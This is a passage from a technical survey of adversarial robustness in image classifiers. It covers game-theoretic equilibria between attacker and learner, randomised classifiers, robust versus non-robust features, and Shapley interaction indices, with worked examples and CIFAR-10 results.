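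Pinot and colleagues then penalize the attacker, either for each example moved or for the average distance moved. They assume that every input could have either label and that the learner may use the sign of any continuous function. With a penalty per example, the attacker moves only the points that can cross the boundary. The strip on each side of the boundary therefore loses that side's class and gains points from the other class. The learner's best response is to swap the labels in the two strips, but then the attack is no longer the best one. They prove that, under either penalty, no deterministic classifier and deterministic attack are best responses to each other.

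They conclude that no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack, but the theorem supports a narrower claim. A learner who has to commit first may still have a best deterministic classifier, though it would prefer a different one after seeing the attack. Standard adversarial training also doesn't penalize the attacker, and Balcan and colleagues cite this as the key difference between their game and the one without an equilibrium.

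Penalising attacks also gives the learner a reason to randomise. Pinot and colleagues take any classifier, find the worst attack on it, and mix in a second classifier that is the best response to that attack. Suppose each attack carries a penalty of 0.3 and the learner uses the first classifier 80% of the time. The attacker now gains 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 by fooling only the first classifier, compared with 0.7 before. Fooling only the second would give the attacker 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is worse than not attacking. Pinot and colleagues prove that a suitable mixture always has a lower worst-case risk than the first classifier alone.

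*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) finds the same deterrent effect in a game that is not zero-sum. The people being classified, such as loan applicants, can change their data at a cost. They all want a favourable decision, whether or not they deserve it. On three tabular datasets, an even mixture of two decision trees beat the best single tree when the cost of changing the data was intermediate.

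On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues' mixture had 55% robust accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to mixtures, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained network. Clean accuracy was 80% for the mixture and 83% for the single network. The robustness gain may be overstated, since Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) report in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that later work found existing methods for building such mixtures more vulnerable than first claimed. Neither the proofs nor the accuracy figures show what features the mixed networks use.

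### Equilibria in mixed strategies

When both players have only a few options, a mixed equilibrium is easy to calculate. Suppose a learner has one classifier that relies on colour and one that relies on shape, and the attacker's budget is enough to disguise either colour or shape but not both. The error rates are:

| | Attack on colour | Attack on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Colour classifier | 50% | 10% |
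| Shape classifier | 20% | 40% |

The game has no pure equilibrium. If the learner classifies by colour, the attacker attacks colour. The learner then switches to shape, the attacker attacks shape, and the learner goes back to colour.

Suppose the learner uses the colour classifier with probability q. Its error rate is 50q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 30q percent if the attacker targets colour, and 10q + 40(1 − q) = 40 − 30q percent if the attacker targets shape. These are equal when q is ⅓, and both are then 30%. By a similar calculation, the attacker targets each feature with probability ½, and the learner's error rate is then 30% whichever classifier it uses. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. A learner that had to commit to one classifier would choose shape and have an error rate of 40%.

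*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) applies this idea to real attacks and defences. It measures how each defence performs against each attack, puts the results in a table like the one above, and finds the equilibrium by linear programming. The calculation only chooses between existing classifiers, and their features are part of its input. The equilibrium probabilities are therefore not a finding about features, even though the learner in the example above uses colour a third of the time.

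Meunier and colleagues prove a much more general result for infinitely many classifiers and attacks. The learner chooses a probability distribution over classifiers, and the attacker may split each example among several perturbed positions within the budget. The loss must be non-negative, bounded, and upper semicontinuous in the input, which roughly means it can jump up at a point but not down. The error rate of an ordinary network meets these conditions, but cross-entropy meets them only if it is bounded.

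Under these conditions, the order of moves does not matter:

$$\inf_{\mu}\;\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right] \;=\; \max_{Q}\;\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right]$$

Here μ is the learner's distribution over the parameters θ, and Q is the distribution of the attacked data. The attacker always has a best choice, but the learner may only get arbitrarily close to one, so in general the theorem guarantees only an approximate equilibrium. An exact equilibrium exists if the learner has finitely many classifiers, or if the set of parameters is compact and the loss never jumps up at a single parameter value. The error rate violates this last condition when an example lies exactly on the decision boundary. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the existence result to a slightly different training game and a regularised version of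 it.

To approximate the equilibrium on CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues trained up to four networks, each on attacks against the current mixture, and adjusted the mixture's probabilities as they went. Robust accuracy was only slightly more than 1 percentage point above that of a single adversarially trained network. Training two networks took about four times as long as standard adversarial training, and training four took about twelve times as long. Randomising therefore helped, but the experiment does not show whether the gain was small because the equilibrium offers little benefit or because training did not get near it. The theorem makes no assumptions about how networks compute their answers, so it applies to networks of any depth but gives no information about their features.

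### When a single classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that whether randomisation is necessary depends on how limited the learner's set of classifiers is. This is why the theorems of Meunier and colleagues and of Pydi and Jog may seem to conflict on the question.

They define the matching penny gap of an example, named after a children's game with coins. It is the share of the mixture that the attacker could fool using a separate perturbation for each classifier, minus the largest share that a single perturbation can fool. The error rate of a mixture under attack is the average error rate of its members under attack minus the average gap. In the one-dimensional example, both rules have an error rate of 1 under attack. The attacker can fool either rule on the points at 0, but not both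 with the same perturbation, so an even mixture has a gap of ½ there. These points make up half the data and the gap is zero elsewhere, so the average gap is ¼ and the mixture's error rate is ¾.

With two classes and free attacks, however, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the mixture. The even mixture answers +1 with probability ½ at the outer points and with probability 0 near the centre. Applying a threshold to these probabilities gives a deterministic classifier. If the threshold is below ½, the classifier answers +1 at the outer points and −1 near the centre, and the attacker can make it wrong every time. If the threshold is above ½, the classifier always answers −1 and is wrong half the time. These two error rates average ¾, which is the mixture's error rate.

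The same averaging works for any randomised two-class classifier, because the attack that most lowers the probability of the correct answer is the best attack at every threshold. At least one threshold must do at least as well as the average. Thresholding a mixture of several networks gives a weighted vote, which may be more complicated than any network in the original set, so randomising can still help a learner who must use one of those networks.

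This argument can fail with three classes. Suppose three equally common classes sit at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1.9, and the attacker can move points by up to 1. Any two classes can meet halfway along a side, but all three cannot meet because the centre is about 1.1 from each corner. A learner who picks between the two possible classes with equal probability wherever they overlap has an error rate of ½. A deterministic learner must choose one class at each of the three meeting points. Each class has two meeting points, and the learner can choose correctly at both for at most one class, so its error rate is at least ⅔.

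*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco-Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) identifies three conditions on the arrangement of the data that are necessary for randomising to help in this way. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) shows that small changes in the arrangement can greatly change the lowest achievable error rate. In its three-class example, that rate is ⅓ for every distribution in a sequence but ⅔ for the sequence's limit.

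*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to losses other than the error rate. At each attacked input, the learner chooses a probability for every class while an opponent chooses how much weight each class receives. Ky Fan's minimax theorem shows that the order of these choices does not matter. All three recent papers analyze the probabilities that a classifier should assign to the labels, but not the patterns it would use to compute them.

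### Different payoffs for attacker and learner

Every game between attacker and learner so far has used the same loss for both. The objection of Robey and colleagues to this rests on how cross-entropy relates to the error rate. Suitably scaled, it is never lower than the error it replaces, so a learner who reduces it also reduces a ceiling on the number of errors. An attacker who increases it only raises the ceiling. In their formulation, the attacker instead maximises the lead of a wrong class over the correct one:

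$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\; \max_{j \ne y}\; \left[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\right]$$

Here f is the network's score for a class. The attack succeeds if the maximum is positive; otherwise, no perturbation within the budget makes a wrong class score higher than the correct one. Maximising this objective is therefore equivalent to maximising the classification error, but the objective still provides gradients. Gradient ascent may, however, miss the true maximum.

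The BETA attack runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation that raises a wrong class's score furthest above the correct class's score. With ten classes, it needs about nine times as many gradient computations as PGD for the same number of steps. In BETA adversarial training, the learner takes an ordinary cross-entropy step on the resulting example.

Robey and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, for the checkpoint that did best on validation data and for the last checkpoint. MART is another variant of adversarial training.

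| Training method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With ten steps, BETA and PGD training are equally robust at their best checkpoints, but only BETA keeps almost all of that robustness to the end of training. Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that robust overfitting comes from giving the attacker the wrong objective. Wang and colleagues found that robust overfitting depended on cuts in the learning rate, and both explanations may be partly right. BETA was not always the stronger attack. On the last PGD-trained network, 40 steps of PGD left 39.45% accuracy and ten steps of BETA left 40.21%. The experiments measured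 only accuracy, so they do not show whether the networks trained with BETA learned different features.

The argument about the attacker does not apply with two classes, because cross-entropy then rises whenever the wrong class's lead does. The same perturbation therefore maximises both objectives, and Robey and colleagues' game is the same as ordinary adversarial training. The learner can still fail to minimise the worst-case error rate. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) gives a condition for when driving the worst-case loss to its minimum also drives the worst-case error rate to its minimum, but no convex loss meets it, including cross-entropy and the hinge loss.

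A classifier can have close to the lowest possible hinge loss under attack and still be wrong every time. Suppose the labels are coin tosses and all inputs lie so close together that the attacker can move any one to any other. A classifier that always gives the same answer errs half the time, which is the best possible. One that scores some inputs 0.01 and the rest −0.01 has an error rate of 1, because the attacker can always find an input whose score has the wrong sign. Yet its hinge loss under attack is 1.01, barely above the minimum of 1. Some non-convex losses do meet the condition, so in two-class problems a zero-sum game with a suitable loss can still lead the learner to the lowest worst-case error rate.

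## Which features neural networks keep under adversarial training

The theorems for general classifiers do not determine which input patterns a network uses. Researchers have studied those patterns in two ways. Some alter the training data so that only certain features predict the label, and test what a network learns from it. Others prove which features gradient descent encodes in the weights of a small network trained on artificial data.

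### Useful and robustly useful features

Most of this work starts from the distinction that Ilyas and colleagues draw between robust and non-robust features. In its formal version, they rescale every feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, because otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some positive ρ, if

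$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some positive γ, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may apply to x, and the infimum is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful feature is non-robust if it does not meet the second condition for any γ.

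The definition lets the attacker target one feature at a time. An attacker facing a whole network must find a single perturbation that does the most damage through all the features together, so a particular attack may leave a non-robust feature intact.

In this framework, a classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so it does not favour a robust feature over an equally useful non-robust one. Adversarial training penalises features that the attacker can reverse.

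### Two experiments with altered training data

To test whether real images contain both robust and non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 meant to keep only the robust ones. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and altered it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the network's last hidden layer. They then gave the altered image the label of x. Because the starting image was unrelated to that label, only features the robust network uses should predict it.

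They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without any attacks. As a control, they built a second dataset from the activations of an ordinarily trained network. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
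| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robust dataset was far more robust than one trained on the original images, even though its training included no attacks. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on which features the training data contains. Changing the data recovered only some of the robustness of adversarial training, which reached 70.90% at the larger budget. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the gap partly to differences between the altered training images and real test images.

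Their other experiment tests whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They chose a target class for each image and used PGD to alter the image, again by at most 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then gave the image that label, which to a person nearly always looks wrong. A new network trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test images when the targets were random and 43.7% when each class had a fixed target, compared with 10% for random guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones.

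Fixed targets make this a harder test. If every altered picture of a cat is labeled "deer", the cat's shape predicts the training label perfectly, and a network that relies on shape will classify real cats as deer. The network can classify real deer correctly only if it has learned something from the perturbations that pushed cats toward "deer".

Fixed targets also rule out an alternative explanation of the 63.3%. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that small perturbations can carry traces of robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can change it by at most 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack can then shift the feature slightly toward the new label, and a network can learn from that shift.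 With fixed targets, the feature starts out strongly correlated with the original class, and a shift of 0.1 is too small to reverse this. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, even though it is lower.

Non-robust features may also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target dataset. Adversarial examples for the original ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that scored higher on real test images, as one would expect if those architectures had learned similar non-robust features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the distinction between robust and non-robust features to medical scans.

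### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The main objection is that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed such examples by designing the attack to fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still classified the altered image correctly. This makes the attack less likely to add patterns that any network would associate with the target class.

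Nakkiran tested how often these images also fooled a newly trained network, then repeated the experiment with fixed targets. In the table, a network that gives the correct label learned from the perturbations, and one that gives the shifted label learned from the visible picture.

| Attack | Success against a new network | Correct label on test images | Shifted label on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
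| PGD, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified attack, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified attack, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified attack fooled its target network more than 98% of the time, but a new network trained on its perturbations learned almost nothing about real images. Whether an adversarial example contains a useful feature therefore depends on how the attacker finds the example.

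Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data has no fragile features. The task is to separate all-black from all-white images, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a ResNet18 had fitted 10,000 training images almost perfectly, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on nearly every test image. The network had bent its decision boundary sharply to fit the wrong labels. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

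Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the other causes would still leave some adversarial examples. They also see support for their account of transfer, since the examples from which networks learned nothing were the ones that did not fool other networks.

Engstrom and colleagues also reply, less convincingly, that networks trained with fixed targets follow the perturbation more than the visible picture. Nakkiran's ℓ2 results for PGD support this claim (33.2% against 27.3%), but the ℓ∞ results contradict it (23.7% against 40.4%). How strongly a network prefers non-robust features evidently depends on the attack and the budget.

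Nakkiran also objects to the definition of useful non-robust features. Any robust feature can be turned into a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural data, for example by adding a term that is zero on natural images and huge on slightly altered ones. By that standard, every dataset has useful non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition allows such combinations, but the fixed-target experiment rules them out as an explanation. With such features, the attack would flip only the added term, the robust part would stay tied to the wrong label, and the network would fail on real images. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the definition alone would suggest.

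*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that the theory of non-robust features leaves out adversarial examples that do not directly use those features, and treats these "adversarial bugs" as a separate class.

### Dense mixtures in the weights

The experiments show that networks can use non-robust features, but not how training puts them into the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, answer this for a network with one hidden layer. Each of their inputs combines a few patterns from a dictionary of d patterns, M₁ to M_d, all at right angles to each other:

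$$x = \mathbf{M}z + \xi, \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}(\langle w^\star, z\rangle)$$

Each entry of the vector z is the amount of one pattern in the input. Only about k of the d entries are non-zero, where k is much smaller than d. The term ξ is noise. The label depends on a weighted sum of the entries of z, with weights w* of similar size.

A linear classifier is easy to attack even when there is no noise and it can get every label right. It responds to all d patterns, even the many that are absent, so an attacker can add a small amount of each and the effects add up. A perturbation of length about 1/√d is enough. Hidden units with a ReLU, a function that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, can filter out these small additions. A network with one unit per pattern withstands perturbations up to nearly 1/√k. With d = 10,000 and k = 30, the two lengths are about 0.01 and 0.18.

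This robust network also classifies clean data almost perfectly, but gradient descent on clean data does not find it. Training starts from random weights, so some units initially align slightly more with one pattern than with the others. Gradient descent increases this difference until the pattern dominates the unit.

Each step also adds a little of every other pattern. The gradient moves a unit's weights in directions that agree with the label on average, and the combined direction Mw* always does. Along this direction, the size of the step is an average of y⟨w*, z⟩ multiplied by quantities that are never negative. Since y is the sign of ⟨w*, z⟩, that product is never negative either. Up to an overall scale, a typical unit ends up as

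$$w_i \approx \mathbf{M}_j + \Theta\!\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)\sum_{j' \ne j} w^\star_{j'}\,\mathbf{M}_{j'}$$

Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum a dense mixture, because it contains a small amount of nearly every pattern. (The symbol Θ means "of this order of magnitude".)

Ignoring constants, with d = 10,000 and k = 30, a clean input changes a unit's response through the mixture by about k/d = 0.003. A perturbation of length 0.15 in the direction of the mixture changes it by about 0.15 × k/√d = 0.045. If 30 units are active, they shift the output in the same direction, by about 1.35 in total. The output on clean data is of order 1, so a shift of this size can reverse the answer.

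Clean training leaves a mixture of features in place because the mixture barely affects clean inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that robust accuracy stays near zero even with unlimited data, very long training and a penalty on large weights. The damaging direction depends on the data rather than the random starting weights, so the same perturbation works against separately trained networks.

The direction Mw* is also a useful non-robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, since it agrees with the label on average and a small perturbation can reverse that agreement. But the network's predictions on clean data come almost entirely from the dominant patterns, and gradient descent learns the mixture as a by-product.

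Allen-Zhu and Li adversarially train a network already trained on clean data, using the one-step fast gradient attack at its full budget. The attacked inputs correlate strongly with the mixtures, so the mixtures raise the loss and gradient descent removes them. On almost all inputs, the resulting network withstands every perturbation within a budget slightly below 1/√k, including attacks stronger than the one used in training. The squared length of the change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of the squared length of the weights. In this theory, the network keeps its features and loses the small mixture that contaminated each one.

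A further theorem shows why the network has to learn its hidden features. If they stay at their random initial values and training changes only how the network combines them, the network's robust error is close to one half or worse, even against very small ℓ∞ attacks. Bose and colleagues' existence theorem for convex sets of classifiers covers learners restricted in this way.

Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for purification in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. They froze the early layers of an adversarially trained network, gave the later layers new random weights, and trained those layers first on clean images and then on attacked ones. Robust accuracy was 0% after clean training and above 42% after adversarial training. For most units in the layer they examined, the weights before and after adversarial training pointed in similar directions, typically with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.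 Neither set of weights resembled the random starting weights.

The similarity is partly a result of stopping adversarial training as soon as accuracy matched that of the original robust network. Training stopped then because individual units could drift much further or even swap places with longer training. The experiment shows that a small change in the weights can be enough for robustness.

In a separate check, Allen-Zhu and Li rebuilt images and perturbations from the features of robust networks, using as few features as possible. Perturbations against clean-trained networks took more features to rebuild than perturbations against robust ones, which supports the idea that the mixtures are dense.

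### Strong sparse features and weak dense ones

In *Feature Purification*, the robust and non-robust parts sit inside the same hidden unit. Li and Li's *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* treats them as separate features that compete during training. An input consists of P patches, like small regions of a photograph. Each class y has one robust pattern u_y and one non-robust pattern v_y, and every patch contains one or the other:

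$$x_p = \alpha_p u_y + \xi_p \quad \text{or} \quad x_p = \beta_p v_y + \xi_p$$

The strengths α and β are positive, and ξ is noise. Robust patches are few but strong, like a cat's ears, while non-robust patches are many but weak, like faint texture across the background. The attacker's budget is about as large as β and much smaller than α, so an attack can erase the weak pattern but only slightly weaken the strong one.

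The network applies a set of filters to each patch, passes each response through a smoothed ReLU, and adds up the results. The smoothed ReLU is zero for negative inputs, grows as the cube of small positive inputs, and becomes linear for larger ones. A network can bring the clean loss close to zero using only the robust patterns or only the non-robust ones, so which kind it relies on depends on which the filters learn first.

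Suppose a filter contains an amount A of its class's robust pattern and B of the non-robust one. Early in training, with c standing for the step size and constants, the updates are approximately

$$A \leftarrow A + c\,A^2 \sum_{p \in \text{robust}} \alpha_p^3, \qquad B \leftarrow B + c\,B^2 \sum_{p \in \text{non-robust}} \beta_p^3$$

The condition that separates the two outcomes is therefore a comparison of sums of cubes. Ordinary training learns the non-robust pattern first if

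$$\sum_{p \in \text{robust}} \alpha_p^3 \;\ll\; \sum_{p \in \text{non-robust}} \beta_p^3$$

In Li and Li's simulation, each input has one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums of the cubed strengths are 8 and 15, so the non-robust pattern grows faster. Its lead widens quickly because growth depends on the square of what the filter has already learned. If the two patterns start equal and grow at these rates, the robust one has only about doubled by the time the non-robust one has become very large. The network then classifies the training data correctly, the loss falls toward zero, and learning nearly stops while the robust pattern is still weak.

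Li and Li prove that ordinary training on this data gives almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. The attack in their proof replaces the correct class's weak pattern with another class's weak pattern in every non-robust patch, and it requires no knowledge of the trained network.

The condition is demanding, because if the robust patches are ten times as strong as the non-robust ones, there must be well over a thousand non-robust patches for each robust one. It also depends on the network, because the exponent comes from the smoothed ReLU. With a fourth power instead of a cube, the robust pattern would have a slight advantage in the simulation, with a sum of 16 against 15.

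In adversarial training, the attack removes a share s of a patch's strength, which multiplies that patch's contribution to learning by (1 − s)³. Li and Li's attacker takes a single gradient step, capped at the attack budget, so the size of the attack depends on how strongly the network responds to the patch, which produces two phases.

While the weights are small, the attack is weak and the network starts to learn the non-robust pattern, as in ordinary training. Once B is large enough, the attack cancels the weak patches almost completely (s is close to 1), and B stops growing. The attacker cannot cancel a strong patch, because s is at most ε/α there, so A keeps growing and eventually dominates. Li and Li prove that the final network classifies almost all test inputs correctly under any attack within the budget.

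The simulation's attack budget is 1.2, so the attack can remove at most 60% of the robust patch. The robust pattern then grows at 0.4³, or about 6%, of its normal rate. For roughly the first 150 epochs, the network had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. After that, the non-robust pattern grew much more slowly, and the robust pattern and robust accuracy started to rise.

To test the theory on real images, Li and Li used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to build robust and non-robust versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). During ordinary training, networks became better at classifying the non-robust versions than the robust ones, and adversarial training shifted learning toward the robust versions. These results match the theory, but the test is partly circular because Li and Li made the non-robust images by matching the activations of an ordinarily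 trained network. Other ordinarily trained networks should therefore classify them easily.

### Gradient steps compared with best responses

In both theories, adversarial training ends in a robust network, whereas in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, alternating best responses can cycle forever. One reason is that the learner in both theories takes only a small gradient step after each attack, so it never completely refits to perturbations that will soon be out of date. This explanation agrees with the MNIST test of Balcan and colleagues, where alternating training did well with one learner step per attack and got worse with more. The attacker can take much larger steps. Allen-Zhu and Li let it use its whole perturbation budget in one step, and in Li and Li's simulation its step size is 1,000, compared with 0.1 for the learner.

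The ReLU also changes what happens when an attack pushes a feature past zero. In the linear game, such an attack gives the learner a reason to reverse the weight. In Li and Li's network, a filter that receives a negative input outputs zero and gets no gradient from that patch, so the attack stops the filter from learning the non-robust pattern but does not directly push it to learn the opposite one.

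Li and Li's attack also comes close to the equilibrium attack in the linear game, which shifts each non-robust feature just far enough to make its mean zero. The network's weight on the non-robust pattern stops growing at about the point where the attack cancels the pattern. Li and Li's attacker can find that intermediate shift because its step grows with the network's response. Unlike in the linear game, the weight on the non-robust pattern does not fall to zero, because the network keeps what it learned in the first phase, but the network relies on that pattern much less than on the robust one.

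An exact attacker might remove the first phase, because if it used its full budget from the beginning, it could cancel the weak patches before the network learned anything from them. Li and Li assume a one-step attack because the worst perturbation has no simple formula for their network, and they leave PGD to future work.

The two theories also differ on which features survive. In *Feature Purification*, adversarial training cleans features that the network already has. In Li and Li's theory, it makes the network rely on features that ordinary training would have left weak. They differ partly because Allen-Zhu and Li start with a clean-trained network, while Li and Li start with random weights. In practice, the starting point hardly affects accuracy. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet-34 reached 46.0% robust accuracy from clean-trained weights and 45.7% from random ones,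 although the features could still differ.

Neither theory explains the loss of clean accuracy. In both theorems the robust network is almost perfect on clean data, but in the same ResNet-34 experiments clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 73.7% even with the better starting point. The data model of Tsipras and colleagues produces a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy, because its robust feature is sometimes wrong and only the non-robust features can make up for it. Real images probably contain non-robust features like these, which adversarial training suppresses, lowering clean accuracy.

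### Extensions since 2025

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) adds detail to the earlier division between robust and non-robust features. It leaves out the non-robust features and divides the robust ones into those specific to one class and those shared between classes, as cars and trucks share wheels. In its three-class model, each class has one feature of its own and shares a different one with each of the other two. A shared feature can withstand every attack and still not distinguish between the two classes that have it, so a feature's usefulness to the learner depends on more than its robustness.

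*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends the patch-based theory to adversarial distillation, in which a robust teacher network guides the training of a smaller or weaker student. Highly robust teachers sometimes fail to improve the student's robustness. The paper attributes this to the teacher's outputs, which can lead the student to learn worse features. The features a network keeps therefore depend on its training targets as well as on the attack.

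*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) applies the distinction between robust and non-robust features to small networks that reconstruct their inputs. Adversarial training made these networks drop exactly the features that were designed to be non-robust.

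## Measuring how input regions act together

The cooperative game is defined for one input at a time, so comparing an image with its attacked copy can show whether the attack changed the effects of individual regions or the interactions between them.

### The interaction of a pair

Let N be the set of all n input variables, and let v(S) again be the network's output when only the variables in S are visible. Take two variables i and j and a set S of other visible variables, called the context. Write Sᵢ, Sⱼ and Sᵢⱼ for the context with i, j or both added. The interaction is

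$$\Delta v(i,j,S) = v(S_{ij}) - v(S_i) - v(S_j) + v(S)$$

The interaction between i and j is the amount that i adds to the output when j is visible, minus the amount it adds when j is masked. In the earlier example of a cat's ear and whiskers, the context is empty and the interaction is 7 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 3. The interaction is negative if two variables together add less than the sum of what they add separately, for instance because either one is enough to identify the animal.

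The result usually depends on what else is visible. Two eyes may interact strongly inside a face and hardly at all on a blank background. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, averages over all contexts:

$$I(i,j) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta v(i,j,S)$$

The fractions give each context size the same total weight. The index also equals i's Shapley value when j is always visible minus i's Shapley value when j is always masked.

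A single average cannot show whether a pair interacts in a nearly empty image or a nearly complete one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, therefore split the index by context size. The interaction of order m is the average over all contexts of exactly m variables:

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \frac{1}{\binom{n-2}{m}} \sum_{|S|=m} \Delta v(i,j,S)$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of such contexts. The order runs from 0 to n − 2, and the Shapley interaction index is the plain average of the interactions at all orders. A low order means that few other variables are visible, but those variables can be scattered over the whole image.

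### How interactions add up to the output

Ren and colleagues prove that the output on the full input is a weighted sum of these interactions, plus what each variable does alone:

$$v(N) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i} \left[v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)\right] + \sum_{i \ne j}\,\sum_{m=0}^{n-2} \frac{n-1-m}{n(n-1)}\, I^{(m)}(i,j)$$

The last sum counts each pair twice, once as (i, j) and once as (j, i).

The weight falls as the order rises because higher-order interactions affect fewer context sizes. The Shapley value of a variable i averages its contribution over context sizes from 0 to n − 1. When a context of m variables gains another variable j, the contribution of i changes by the interaction of i and j in the smaller context, and on average that change carries over to all larger contexts. An interaction of order m therefore affects n − 1 − m of the sizes, from all but one at order 0 to only one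 at the highest order.

Summed over all pairs, interactions of order m contribute n − 1 − m times their average. With 256 variables, order 0 contributes 255 times its average, and order 243 (about 0.95n) only 12 times. A large change in high-order interactions may therefore explain only a small part of a change in the output.

### An example with three variables

Suppose that v starts at 0 and gains 1 if variable 1 is visible, another 2 if variables 1 and 2 are both visible, and another 3 if all three are visible. The outputs are then:

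| Visible variables | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

For the pair (1, 2), the interaction of order 0 is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2. At order 1 the only context is variable 3, and the interaction is 6 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 5. The other two pairs have interactions of 0 at order 0 and 3 at order 1.

With n = 3, the weight is 1/3 at order 0 and 1/6 at order 1. The sum counts each pair twice, so the weights per pair are 2/3 and 1/3. Variable 1 alone contributes 1, order 0 contributes 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, and order 1 contributes 1/3 × (5 + 3 + 3) = 11/3. The total is 6, as expected.

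Suppose an attack changes the three-way term from 3 to −3, so the full output falls from 6 to 0. A different attack could produce the same fall by changing the term for variables 1 and 2 from 2 to −4. The table compares the two attacks.

| | Original | Three-way term attacked | Two-way term attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair (1, 2), order 0 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Pair (1, 2), order 1 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Pairs (1, 3) and (2, 3), order 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
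| Pairs (1, 3) and (2, 3), order 1 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Full output | 6 | 0 | 0 |

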